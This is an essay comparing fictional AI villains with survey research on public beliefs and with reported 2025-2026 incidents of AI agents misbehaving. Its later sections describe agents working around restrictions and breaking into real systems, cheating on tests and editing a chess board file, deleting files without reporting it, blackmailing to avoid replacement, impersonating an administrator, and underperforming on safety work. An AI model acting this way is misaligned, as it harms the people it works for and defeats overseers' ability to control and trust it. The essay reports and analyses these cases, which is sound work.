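Writers and directors, including Čapek and Cameron, tend to explain their machines as a way of showing something about people. A machine with human feelings is the obvious choice for a story about servitude or lost compassion. Kubrick, however, gave HAL feelings partly as a forecast, citing computer theorists who expected clever machines to develop emotions. The researchers' complaint is therefore fairer to him than to Čapek.

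Resentment is less clearly necessary for a final fight. VIKI and AUTO both get one, and they only have to obstruct the heroes. Malice makes the audience want the machine to lose. That may be why M3GAN and the remake's Chucky both become spiteful so late, just when a child has to destroy a companion.

HAL is the best evidence that a villain doesn't need a grudge. It has a voice, a red eye and a reason that anyone can follow, and the American Film Institute ranked it among the greatest villains. A face and a voice make a machine seem like a person, but a writer can use them without making the machine hate anyone. Stanton included a robot rebellion in his early version of *WALL-E* and later removed it.

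Films without a resentful machine usually get their drama from the people who gave the orders. In *WarGames*, it comes from McKittrick and his faith in automation. In *M3GAN*, as Wan wanted, the killings follow from Gemma's decision. Gemma feels guilty and has a change of heart, so the film doesn't need M3GAN to do either.

Critics don't seem to require that the machines resent people. In Noessel's averages, titles about unreasonable optimizers score 60%, close to the 64% for evil AI, and titles in which humans are immaterial to AI score 76%. Titles about machines that spontaneously develop sentience or emotions score only 42%. Small differences mean little, because the samples are small and Noessel had to use the same high score for every episode of *Black Mirror*.

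Sequels are harder to write when the machine has no feelings. A machine that only pursues a goal can become more capable, but it can't regret anything or forgive anyone, and a studio with a popular character will want it to do more than repeat itself. M3GAN gains a conscience in her sequel, and later Terminator films give Skynet a face and a voice.

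## What audiences take from these stories

Researchers who object to stories about rebel machines think that films teach people to fear the wrong thing. If they are right, someone raised on *The Matrix* would check real AI for hatred or signs of consciousness, and relax if they found neither. Testing this claim requires knowing what people believe about dangerous AI, whether films gave them that belief, and what motive they think the machine would have. Surveys provide plenty of evidence about beliefs, but there is less evidence about their causes and very little about the motives people imagine.

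### How many people expect a takeover

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 UK adults and asked those who had heard of AI about eight common stories about its future. Forty-four percent recognised one of these, "Uprising", from the media or conversation, 45% found it concerning and 7% found it exciting. Thirty percent thought it likely to come true and 16% unlikely. Slightly more people (51%) were concerned that they would come to rely too much on machines, which would replace them in jobs and relationships.

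For "Uprising", people rated the statement that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention a rebellion despite the name. Computers could become more powerful because they hated people, because they pursued some other goal, or because people handed them the power. Nobody asked the 45% who were worried about this outcome how they thought it would happen.

People seldom mention a takeover when they describe AI in their own words. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Almost half made general comments about technology, such as "robots" or "computer". Thirteen percent described some danger, but most of them mentioned surveillance, lost jobs or a vague unease. Only 56 people mentioned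 a takeover or the end of the world. Eleven percent mentioned science fiction; 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and 10 named HAL or *2001*.

Many more people accept that AI might be able to take over the world when a survey lists it as an option. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) gave 1,222 Americans a list of things AI might be able to do, and 228 ticked "take over the world".

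| Survey | What people had to do | Share who gave the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues | Say what first comes to mind about AI | 3% mentioned a takeover or the end of the world |
| Nader and colleagues | Tick what AI can do | 19% ticked "take over the world" |
| Cave and colleagues | Rate how likely computers are to become more powerful than people | 30% thought it likely |

The wording and the countries differ, so the table can't show how many people expect a takeover. It suggests that most people are familiar with the idea but don't think of it first. Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, reached a similar conclusion from 25 two-hour interviews for the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how the public understands social issues. The Americans they interviewed thought of Alexa and Fitbit more readily than of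 "robots taking over". But the interviewers were asking about policing, child welfare and health care, which may have made people less likely to mention science fiction.

Most of these people answered before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They had little experience of a machine that could hold a conversation, so their answers may be a poor guide to what the public thinks now.

### Harmless because it has no feelings

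In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, also by Rethink Priorities, reports on a new sample, in which 31.2% disagreed, and sorts the reasons they gave. One answer could contain several reasons.

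| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it isn't sentient | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

The people in the 5% group come closest to the audience the researchers worry about. One wrote that AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over, because such systems "don't experience actual emotion". Another saw no big problem because, they thought, AI can't have consciousness. Both assume that a machine needs feelings to do anything terrible. That fits Roy Batty in *Blade Runner*, but the broom in *Fantasia* floods the workshop without having any feelings.

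However, this group is tiny, at about 17 people, or less than 2% of everyone who took the survey. Rethink Priorities mentions that two people, or 0.6% of those who disagreed, brought up AI's lack of a body, so about 330 people disagreed in all, and 5% of them is about 17. Some of the 17 said only that AI isn't intelligent or independent enough to be dangerous, which is a different argument. People answering an open question also write down only what occurs to them, and many more might have agreed that AI is harmless without feelings if the survey had suggested it.

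The answers about control are nearly twice as common, and they may be better evidence that people haven't absorbed the idea of an indifferent optimizer. One person was reassured that AI will "only do as programed", but the machines in *Rick and Morty* and *Silicon Valley* cause trouble by doing exactly that. Another, who admitted not fully understanding AI, couldn't see why anyone would be unable to shut off a dangerous computer. HAL and M3GAN both resist being shut off, but evidently not every viewer remembers this.

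Rethink Priorities did not sort the comments of people who agreed with the statement, so its figures can't show whether the worried majority had in mind a machine that hates people, a machine with a badly chosen goal, or people misusing AI.

A larger group thinks AI already has feelings. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023. They found that 18.8% thought some existing AI was sentient, and 69% would support a ban on sentient AI. Some supporters of a ban probably feared an awakening, but others may have wanted it for the AI's own sake, so that nobody builds a machine that can suffer. That concern was a large part of Fernandez and colleagues' case against building conscious machines. Respondents also rated language models on self-awareness, having their own motivations and seeking power as separate traits.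 These ratings are more useful for the question of motive, because someone can think a system seeks power without thinking it has woken up.

In a pilot survey for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), FrameWorks Institute researchers tested whether a plain definition would change the picture of AI as a conscious being. The 250 respondents first defined AI in their own words, and the idea of a sentient, autonomous entity was one of four themes in their answers. Each person then read one of five short definitions, and 21% said afterwards that their understanding had changed. Two definitions worked best. Both increased the number of people who described AI as finding patterns in data and made people less likely to dwell on sentience. One stated that AI has no awareness or consciousness like a human's. The other described AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts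 of data, without mentioning consciousness.

This result is modest. Everyone read a definition, so there was no comparison group, and some people may have repeated what they had just read. The researchers also recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one in 2024 and found substantial differences in attitudes to AI, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex.

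The definitions might also have the unwanted effect of reassuring people who think that only a conscious machine is dangerous. Such people could reasonably conclude that a process for finding patterns is nothing to worry about. The pilot couldn't detect this, because none of its nine AI questions dealt with whether AI might harm anyone. FrameWorks' whole project involved 8,255 people, 7,867 of them in three survey experiments that ended in March 2023. Those experiments tested ways of explaining how AI picks up human bias, so they had little to do with machines that turn on people for reasons of their own.

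### Do films put the idea there?

*Cultivation* is the theory that long exposure to a medium's repeated stories shapes what people believe about the world. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in 1976, when television was the dominant medium. Under this theory, a single film may change nobody's mind, but hundreds of similar stories could gradually make their version of events seem normal.

Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, uses *mental models*, people's rough pictures of how something behaves and why, to explain how this might work for robots. If someone keeps seeing silver, humanoid robots attack people on screen, violence becomes part of their mental model of a robot. They may then expect violence from a real silver robot that has done nothing to suggest it. Stories of awakening could likewise lead people to expect that any sufficiently advanced machine will wake up, which is the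 expectation Christian exploits in *M3GAN 2.0*.

To test the theory, Banks asked 410 Americans what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They then named as many robot characters as they could, up to nine, and rated how good and how sympathetic each one was. Finally, they watched a video of a real robot and judged it. The most common words in their descriptions of robots were about tasks, programming, machines and people, and none of the 25 main keywords related to violence, feelings or revolt.

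Banks found no link between the number of characters people could name and what they put in their descriptions. This is weak evidence against cultivation, because Banks's statistics imply that the test included only 49 of the 410 people, too few to detect a small effect. Banks also found no link between how people rated the characters and their descriptions, in tests that used nearly the whole sample.

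In Banks's study, people who felt more warmly about the robot characters they remembered were somewhat more inclined to trust the real robot and to say they would work with it. The relationship was weak, with the two sets of ratings sharing about 7% of their variation. It could run in either direction, since someone who already likes robots will probably feel for WALL-E. Banks also points out that remembering characters isn't the same as watching a lot of films, and cultivation theory is about how much people watch.

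Brewer and colleagues asked people how often they watched science fiction, then interviewed 1,205 of them again about six months later. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, based on whether people favored developing, funding or banning it. Viewing alone predicted almost no change in support. Each step up in frequency, such as from a few times a month to a few times a week, went with a rise of 0.02 points, well within the margin of error.

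Watching science fiction mattered slightly more in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, frequent viewers of science fiction scored 2.89 and non-viewers 2.30. Talking about technology seemed to have the opposite effect. Frequent viewers who often discussed it with friends, family or colleagues scored 1.77, while those who never did scored 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favorable, made friendly machines seem more believable, while people talking about films preferred to discuss the frightening ones. This is plausible, but the survey did not record what people discussed or which films they watched. Together, the combinations explained less than one additional percentage point of the differences between people.

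Nader and colleagues asked people where they got their information about AI. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. But people who thought that entertainment portrays AI realistically had 1.3 times the odds of believing that a takeover is possible.

That ratio makes the difference sound larger than it is. Of the 455 people who found screen AI realistic, 108 (24%) thought AI could take over the world, compared with 33 (19%) of the 175 who found it unrealistic. On those counts alone, chance would produce a gap that big about one time in five. The paper's p-value is much lower, at 0.005, perhaps because the calculation also included people who gave a neutral answer about realism. Even a solid link would not show which belief led to the other, since people who already expect a takeover have good reason to call *The Terminator*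 realistic.

Only an experiment can rule that out. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran one within the survey of 1,936 people that Brewer and colleagues later used for their first round of interviews. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no pictures, pictures of virtual assistants, pictures of friendly household robots, or pictures of the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film. The last group had 548 people. Some people also read that AI could improve lives, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", and some both.

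The pictures alone made no detectable difference to support for AI, and accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in it. The text had a slightly larger effect, with people who read only the hopeful sentence about a sixth of a standard deviation more supportive than people who read only the frightening one. Pictures mattered a little when they matched the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22 on the same scale from 0 to 4, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the assistants with the hopeful sentence. Those two groups differed in both text and pictures, so the half-point gap can't be attributed to the pictures alone.

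The experiment is good evidence that a glimpse of a famous villain doesn't turn people against AI, but much weaker evidence about the effect of films. None of the participants watched a story, and the image of a Terminator must have been familiar to most of them already. If cultivation works at all, it had affected most Americans years before the experiment began.

The same problem affects every comparison between heavy and light viewers. People who never watch science fiction still hear jokes about Skynet and see the Terminator at the top of newspaper articles. If nearly everyone has picked up the same idea, the two groups will differ little, however much films did to spread it. Cultivation theory could still be right, but this makes it hard to disprove, and finding no difference between the groups is not evidence for it.

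Films may also teach people the opposite of what the researchers fear. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a study of what patients and the public think about medical AI, quotes a focus-group member who probably first learned of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films. This person came away thinking that AI belonged to "a fantasy world". Some of the people who disagreed with the extinction statement took the same view, and one thought that worried people "watch a little too many sci fi movies". For these viewers, *The Terminator* makes any danger from AI look like fiction, whatever the machine's motive.

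### Why people think the machine did it

None of these studies asked viewers why the AI in a film harmed anyone. Nader and colleagues came close by asking people about fifteen films, series and games, but they asked only whether the portrayal of AI was realistic and whether it was positive. Here are their realism results for five titles, next to the machines' reasons for doing harm in each.

| Title | Realistic | Unrealistic | Why its machines do harm |
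|---|---|---|---|
| *I, Robot* | 51% | 29% | An over-broad order |
| *Westworld* | 47% | 34% | In the series, a grievance |
| *2001* | 44% | 35% | Conflicting orders and the threat of disconnection |
| The *Terminator* films | 35% | 49% | Mostly survival |
| *The Matrix* | 29% | 51% | In Smith's case, loathing |

There is at most a weak pattern of audiences believing in machines that follow orders and doubting those that hate people, and *Westworld* is an exception. People may also have been judging something other than the machines' motives, such as whether anyone could build a household robot or farm human bodies for electricity.

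In answer to another of the survey's questions, 228 people thought that AI could take over the world, but only 87 thought that it could feel emotion. Even if all 87 also believed in a takeover, at least 141 of the 228, more than three in five, thought AI could take over without also thinking it could feel emotion. Those people were not picturing a machine that is angry now. They may have expected it to acquire feelings later, or they may not have thought about its reasons at all.

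Before the survey, Nader and colleagues held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas and showed them clips from *Terminator 2*. Only one participant called doomsday scenarios realistic. That person expected a machine that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to "accidentally turn the world into ash" while trying to optimize some product. Even after watching the clips, this participant described an indifferent optimizer rather than a machine like Skynet. But the groups included computer science students, who may well have come across the idea in class.

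In the FrameWorks interviews, too, people imagined robots taking over because of their ability more than their anger. Conklin and colleagues report that people assumed AI would keep improving and reasoned that it must eventually overtake them. When the interviewees considered how AI might do harm today, they blamed glitches or "bad actors", meaning people who misuse it. They thought of the technology itself as objective and free of emotion, so they expected any malice to come from the user. These explanations don't easily account for a machine that works perfectly and does damage because somebody gave it the wrong goal, as Gemma's doll does when it kills the bully.

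Descriptions of a particular film can also show what motives people see in it. In *M3GAN*, Gemma states aloud that the doll's goal is to protect Cady. But the opening of Wikipedia's article on the film omits that goal and describes an awakening followed by a rebellion, in which M3GAN develops self-awareness and becomes hostile.

Of the seven accounts of the film, one describes an awakening and the other six start from the order M3GAN was given. Cooper, Johnstone, Mowshowitz and /Film's article on the ending use the order to explain the whole story, but according to Looper and Aaronson, M3GAN drops it in the last act.

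Seven accounts can't show what most viewers think, especially when two come from people who made the film and two from people who write about AI safety. The /Film and Looper articles explain the ending, so their writers had to think harder about motive than someone summing up a horror film in a sentence. The comparison does show that a summary can leave out a machine's goal even when the dialogue states it. Wikipedia's version has some basis in the film, since it takes M3GAN's line about her new primary user as an awakening and applies that reading to the whole plot.

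Eden calls Skynet malevolent and TNW describes it as obedient, and both descriptions go beyond the films' dialogue. Both were writing about the dangers of AI, and each description suits the argument it appears in. An ordinary viewer who saw the film once, years ago, probably remembers Skynet no more accurately.

Researchers could easily ask viewers of *M3GAN* whether the bully would have been safe from a doll with no feelings. Viewers who thought she was rebelling should say yes, while those who understood that she was following her instructions to protect Cady should say no, because the bully was hurting Cady and a doll with no feelings would have had the same instructions.

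## Which portrayal is closer to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

Researchers who criticize stories about rebel machines assume that real AI would behave more like an indifferent optimizer. When most of them first said so, no AI system could do enough by itself to test the idea. By 2026 companies were running *agents*, language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks on their own. Some of these agents have behaved like the broom in *Fantasia*, while others have acted more like the machines in stories that turn on people, partly because the models learned from such stories.

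### Getting around restrictions

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described four kinds of action that Claude had taken on real websites without being asked. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching pages. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

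Anthropic says the effects were minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they happened, so nobody outside the company can tell how common they are.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent example tasks for random web pages and then perform them. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe anyone. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid filling in forms.

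Summer had the same trouble with Rick's car in *Rick and Morty*, but everything the car did helped keep her safe. Nothing in Claude's task made sending a false tip to a murder inquiry better than filling in a harmless form on another page, so the tip looks more like carelessness than a relentless search for the best option.

The more serious cases came from cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Claude's task was to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems.

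Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. To publish malicious software in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. Money was an instrumental goal, several steps removed from a practice exercise. When it could not buy a number, it found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the software, and Mythos 5 used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

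Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The repair robots in *Doctor Who* made a similar mistake when they took Madame de Pompadour for a part of their ship, which was named after her.

Anthropic found that the models had been reckless in the narrow pursuit of a task, but it found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight. That is close to the definition of an indifferent optimizer, but some details don't fit. Unlike the broom, which never tries to stop, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. Another model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, though it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode.

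Mythos 5 also made excuses, repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to conclude that the situation was real. When researchers edited the record to make the danger clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might do real harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Explaining away awkward evidence is a more human failing, because an optimizer that cared only about the exercise would not have needed an excuse.

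### How often agents cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of this in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Combined with the figures in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the results for some of the 20 models are:

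| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case that would fit the plot of *Silicon Valley*. Someone asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

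A chess experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research resembles *WarGames*. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how the researchers told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they can't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game in 88% of its runs. In one run, it edited the file that stored the board. Like the WOPR, it was told to win but not which ways of winning counted.

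Training can produce this habit without giving a model any desire for points. In a hypothetical example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the automatic tests 40% of the time, while a trick that fools the tests passes 90% of the time. Training rewards the trick more than twice as often, which strengthens it. The model may then tend to fool tests, just as Halberstadt's walking figure learned to go right.

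Gray Swan tested all the models on the same scenarios, but their rates of cheating varied, and some of the most capable models cheated least. This suggests that such cheating is not the natural behavior of every capable machine with a goal, and that developers can evidently train much of it away. A low score still doesn't guarantee good behavior, as Anthropic admits that its own testing before release gave no warning of misbehavior as serious as that of Mythos 5.

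*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on teams of agents built from six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. That could be a sensible response to learning what works, but most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. Imitation seems to explain this better than goal pursuit does, because a method that has just failed is of little use to a system that only maximizes its score.

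### Understanding an order without following it

Some critics now argue that language models show that the fear of misspecified objectives is overstated. If Mickey asked a language model to plan the filling of his cauldron, it would assume that he didn't want the workshop flooded or anyone drowned. It has learned this from human writing, so nobody has to enter −10 for a flood by hand. The critics also say that models usually do what people mean, as well as recognizing it.

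This is a strong objection to Son of Anton and the clockwork robots as pictures of current AI. It is weaker against M3GAN, or the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because both understand people well enough. A system that understands an intention can act on it, but something else has to make it do so.

AI models mostly follow everyday requests that they understand. They more often understand an instruction and still break it when a task is hard and a shortcut is available. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on cybersecurity exercises and counted it as cheating when a model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Two of them understood the rules they broke. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6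 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but allowed itself exceptions.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether more explicit instructions reduce cheating by giving 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The first set didn't mention cheating. The second told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The strictest listed the banned behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest one. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with a warning than without one.

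As the warnings grew stricter, cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test, much as Rick's car moved from killing people to paralysing them. But the car never did anything Summer had already forbidden, whereas the models broke explicit rules. Their fault wasn't taking orders too literally, and a machine that took them literally would have behaved better in this experiment.

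The critics have a better argument than comprehension alone. If a model can tell good outcomes from bad ones, developers can use it to judge other systems instead of relying on a score as crude as the broom's. Such a model would notice the flood, but the system it judges may find ways to mislead it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's talk of a simulation, but they caught the other incidents they were tested on.

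So the critics are right that a badly worded request is no longer the most likely source of trouble. The objective is now more often misspecified in training, where an automatic test rewards work that only looks finished. Today's systems can understand a request like Mickey's for water in ordinary English, but their developers still have to decide what to reward during training.

Users' complaints give a rough idea of what this looks like outside laboratories. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving and uses a language model to label them. Overeagerness is the most common label, at 43.4%, compared with 17.2% for destructive actions and 6.0% for reward hacking. One report can have several labels, nobody has verified the incidents, and people rarely post about agents that did what they asked. Still, an agent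 that does more than anyone wanted is closer to the stifling humanoids in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" than to Skynet or the broom.

### Models that have read about evil machines

Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, including science fiction, film reviews and warnings about AI. A model placed in the role of an AI facing shutdown has therefore been trained on many examples of what such a character does next. By giving models this behaviour to imitate, films could make the rebellious machine a more accurate portrayal than it was when Cameron wrote *The Terminator*.

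In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests in which models from several developers worked for fictional companies. In the best-known test, the model read the company's email and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace it. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that rates of misconduct reached as high as 96%, and that misconduct was most likely when a model faced replacement or a conflict with its assigned goal. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and leaving a man to die.

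The same two triggers explain HAL's behavior in *2001* and *2010*. The researchers had also built a plot in which the model had an obvious secret to use and few other options. The 96% figure therefore shows how models could behave in a contrived story, but it is very weak evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

Some later cases look more like disobedience for its own sake. Anthropic's follow-up case studies from 2026 describe models acting on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to steer a human coworker. Nobody had assigned those goals, so these cases don't fit the portrayal of a machine that follows its orders too literally, and they don't involve hatred either.

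Anthropic came to attribute the blackmail partly to the text the models were trained on. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as tracing it to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Testing that belief requires changing the text and seeing whether the behavior changes.

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained fairly small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents about AIs behaving badly made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about AIs behaving well cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This is good evidence that portrayals of AI influence models, and it is stronger than any evidence that they influence human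 viewers. But the added documents were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how much *The Terminator* contributes. The researchers who complain about *The Terminator* have also written a great deal about machines that resist being switched off, such as Russell's coffee-fetching robot, and a model could learn the same behavior from that writing.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes ways to reduce misbehavior in older Claude models. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases much like the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits. Teaching a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on one test to about zero. Since people rather than machines faced those dilemmas, misbehavior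 can evidently be reduced without better stories about machines, even if bad stories helped cause it.

A model can also start to act like a villain after learning to cheat. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which a model trained on real coding tasks learned to cheat at them. It then began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety tools, though no one had trained it to do these things. This behaviour was much less common when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The most likely explanation is that a model that cheats against the rules also learns that it is the kind of character who breaks them. The result makes the jump from serving a goal to general villainy, which Aaronson disliked in *M3GAN*, seem a little less far-fetched, although the experiment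 involved nothing like M3GAN's sense of betrayal by Cady.

### A role or a grievance

A model can play a resentful machine without resenting anyone. If it is playing a role, changing the situation or the stories it learned from should change its behavior. A grievance is directed at a particular person for something they did. It should outlast the situation that prompted it, and an apology might settle it. The blackmail tests show no sign of such a grievance. The executive was a threat because he planned to replace the model, and there is no reason to think the model would have bothered him once he dropped the plan.

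The success of retraining doesn't prove that the models were only acting out a learned role, since training might remove a real grievance just as easily. It also doesn't rule out a future conscious system that retaliates for mistreatment, which Fernandez and colleagues thought possible.

Some evidence suggests that this behavior is more than recitation. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity inside an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they labelled "desperation". It rose under pressure and made the model more likely to attempt blackmail and to cheat on a programming task. The same internal state therefore contributed to blackmail, which looks like a rebel's behavior, and to cheating, which looks like an optimizer's. Whether or not the model felt anything, desperation differs from resentment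 and is closer to HAL's fear as Bowman removes its memory than to Agent Smith's disgust.

Unlike an actor playing Roy Batty, who doesn't really crush anyone's skull, an AI agent playing a blackmailer can harm a real victim, because it can send real emails if somebody has given it an email account.

The difference between the two portrayals does matter for how people describe these systems. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that calling software "rogue" treats it as a person and hides more important questions. One of his examples is a group of OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They posed as its administrator by replacing a letter in the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. The agents were using the wiki to solve the tasks they had been set, though they did cooperate and deceive people, which from outside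 looks like a conspiracy. "Rogue" is a fair word for agents that escape their limits, and Moody's objection is strongest where readers take the word to mean that the agents wanted to be free.

Neither portrayal covers a case OpenAI reported in November 2026. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes how one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research, and links the decline to the model's ethical doubts.
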